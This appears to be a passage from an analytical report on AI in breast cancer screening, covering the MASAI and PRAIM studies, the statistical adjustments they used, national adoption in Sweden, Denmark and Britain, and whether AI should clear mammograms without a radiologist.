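The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that AI prevented many cancers from being missed. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

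Some of those extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those does more damage than good. The position paper takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since the next round should find fewer cancers if these were detected earlier.

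### What MASAI leaves open

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it can't show what would happen if AI cleared any of them without a radiologist. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals. The trial also used AI both to choose the number of readers and to mark suspicious areas, so it can't separate the effects of these two uses.

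If radiologists in MASAI overlooked cancers because the AI had not marked them, the cancers that surfaced within two years are among the 82. Readers' sensitivity fell sharply in experiments with many unmarked cancers, but those experiments could not show whether the harm would outweigh the AI's benefits in actual screening. In MASAI, any such harm was too small to do so, at least among moderately to highly experienced radiologists in the first years of use. Radiologists might rely on the AI more after a decade. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring partly because the AI's influence might change over time.

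The results also come from one country, one type of mammography machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version, Transpara 1.7, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would therefore send more of the cancers found at screening to two radiologists, but over half of the interval cancers would still go to only one.

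Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. Regulators and hospitals can't repeat a trial of this length for every update to the AI. A programme with linked records can compare two versions on old mammograms much faster, as this study did, but that test can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version.

### The PRAIM study

Germany's PRAIM study covered more women than MASAI but let radiologists choose whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the team work for Vara, which makes the AI.

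Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could use Vara's viewing software. The AI tagged about 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed no result until the radiologist had read the mammogram. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, a "safety net" alert then showed the location of the possible cancer. The alert is a commercial example of having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's output, but the "normal" tag is visible from the start.

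The study counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one radiologist reported it with Vara's AI viewer. Radiologists could see the AI's tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom tools and made it easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53% in the other group. The AI group therefore contained a larger share of women who were likely to be healthy, which would make AI appear to find fewer cancers.

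The team discovered this during the study and changed its analysis plan. For each examination, it estimated the probability *p* that the radiologists would use AI, based on who they were and whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal. Examinations read with AI then received a weight of 1 − *p*, and the others a weight of *p*. Suppose a pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 "normal" examinations. Each of the 90 would count as 0.1 and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so both groups would have a total weight of 9. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

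| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The confidence interval for the adjusted increase in detection is 5.7% to 30.8%. Adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a rise in recalls into a slight fall. A group with more healthy women should have had fewer recalls before adjustment, not more, so presumably the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women.

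The adjusted figures are more credible than the raw ones, but they depend on the team accounting for everything that affected both the choice of software and the result. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect if the adjustment worked, found a difference of 0.8%. But its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it could have missed a moderate bias. MASAI avoids this problem because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The best support for PRAIM's main finding is that MASAI also found more cancers with AI.

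In PRAIM, the safety net alerted radiologists on 2,233 examinations after they had seen nothing suspicious. They changed their minds on 1,077, and further tests found 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though a second reader might have caught some. Nobody could yet tell how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct. The study followed women for at least 200 days, which was too short to count interval cancers. The team planned to count them after two to three years.

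Radiologists may have searched examinations tagged "normal" less carefully and missed cancers as a result. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the other group, or 1.3 and 2.3 per 10,000. However, these counts are small, and the two groups contained different women and radiologists. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert.

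Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI. The gains elsewhere would have far outnumbered the few cancers lost among the tagged examinations. This is the strongest argument so far for letting AI clear mammograms alone, but it leaves out cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations in the same way.

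### Changes in screening programmes

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång says that many Swedish regions have started introducing AI-supported screening and that more will probably follow. She calls the bar for adopting it "rather low" because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems.

Denmark has also used AI in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, cancer detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. These figures look even better than MASAI's, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, advises caution when comparing a programme's results from before and after it introduced AI. Equipment, staff and the women attending can all change over the same period.

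Other countries are still testing AI. Britain's EDITH trial will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*. Norway is also running a trial, according to *The future of AI in breast screening*, an interview published by the Irish health service (HSE). The HSE's *Advancing screening in Ireland* says that Ireland plans to introduce AI in its breast programme before its diabetic eye programme. Local testing has already proved useful in Britain, where researchers ran Google's AI in the background at 12 sites and found that the new data differed enough from the archive that the AI needed new thresholds.

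The changes reported in Sweden and Denmark mostly reduce how much radiologists read. These reports don't describe AI clearing mammograms alone, although a region could have started doing so without much publicity. Proposals to let AI clear mammograms alone rest on retrospective data or models. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Replacing one of two readers can save at most half of the reading, so a 70% cut means that no radiologist would look at some of the mammograms.

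*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the British programme and finds that replacing both readers with AI would probably be the most cost-effective option. It estimates savings of about £26 million a year, compared with annual spending of £199 million. The estimate depends on AI being as accurate in practice as in the model. Britain still uses two readers.

### Measured outcomes or staff shortages

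Staff shortages give screening programmes a strong reason to want AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that Britain's shortfall of clinical radiologists will reach 40% by 2028. Double reading uses radiologists' time on mammograms that are nearly all normal. Lång and her colleagues present their results partly as a way to reduce that workload.

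But shortages alone have not led programmes to delegate reading. Britain has a severe shortage, yet its programme is running a large trial before it changes the rules, and Norway is also testing first. This fits the idea that programmes delegate only once somebody has measured the consequences.

The timing in Sweden fits less well. Lång said that many regions had already started using AI when her team announced the interval cancer results. At least some of them must have decided on earlier evidence, which showed that with AI radiologists read less and found more cancers, but not whether they missed more or fewer. So those regions can't have required the count of missed cancers, the figure that makes screening unusually auditable, before adopting AI. They did have a randomised trial, which American clinics lacked when they adopted CAD.

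Double reading may matter as much as either explanation. Hospitals are also short of radiologists for chest X-rays and CT scans, but usually only one radiologist reads each of those. A breast screening programme can remove one of its two readers and still have a doctor responsible for every result, so it doesn't need new rules on liability. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI has spread as a tool used in addition to that radiologist. According to HSE's interview, some American patients now pay for this through their insurance.

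If double reading explains the difference, we would expect programmes to keep one human reader on every mammogram, however good the results. If measured outcomes explain it, we would expect them to drop that reader for low-risk mammograms once a trial shows that AI can safely clear these alone. Such a trial is feasible because, with the same outcome and margin as MASAI, it would need roughly as many women, and Britain's current trial is more than six times that size. Programmes that declined to run one, or that kept a reader on every mammogram after a good result, could no longer cite unmeasured errors as their reason.
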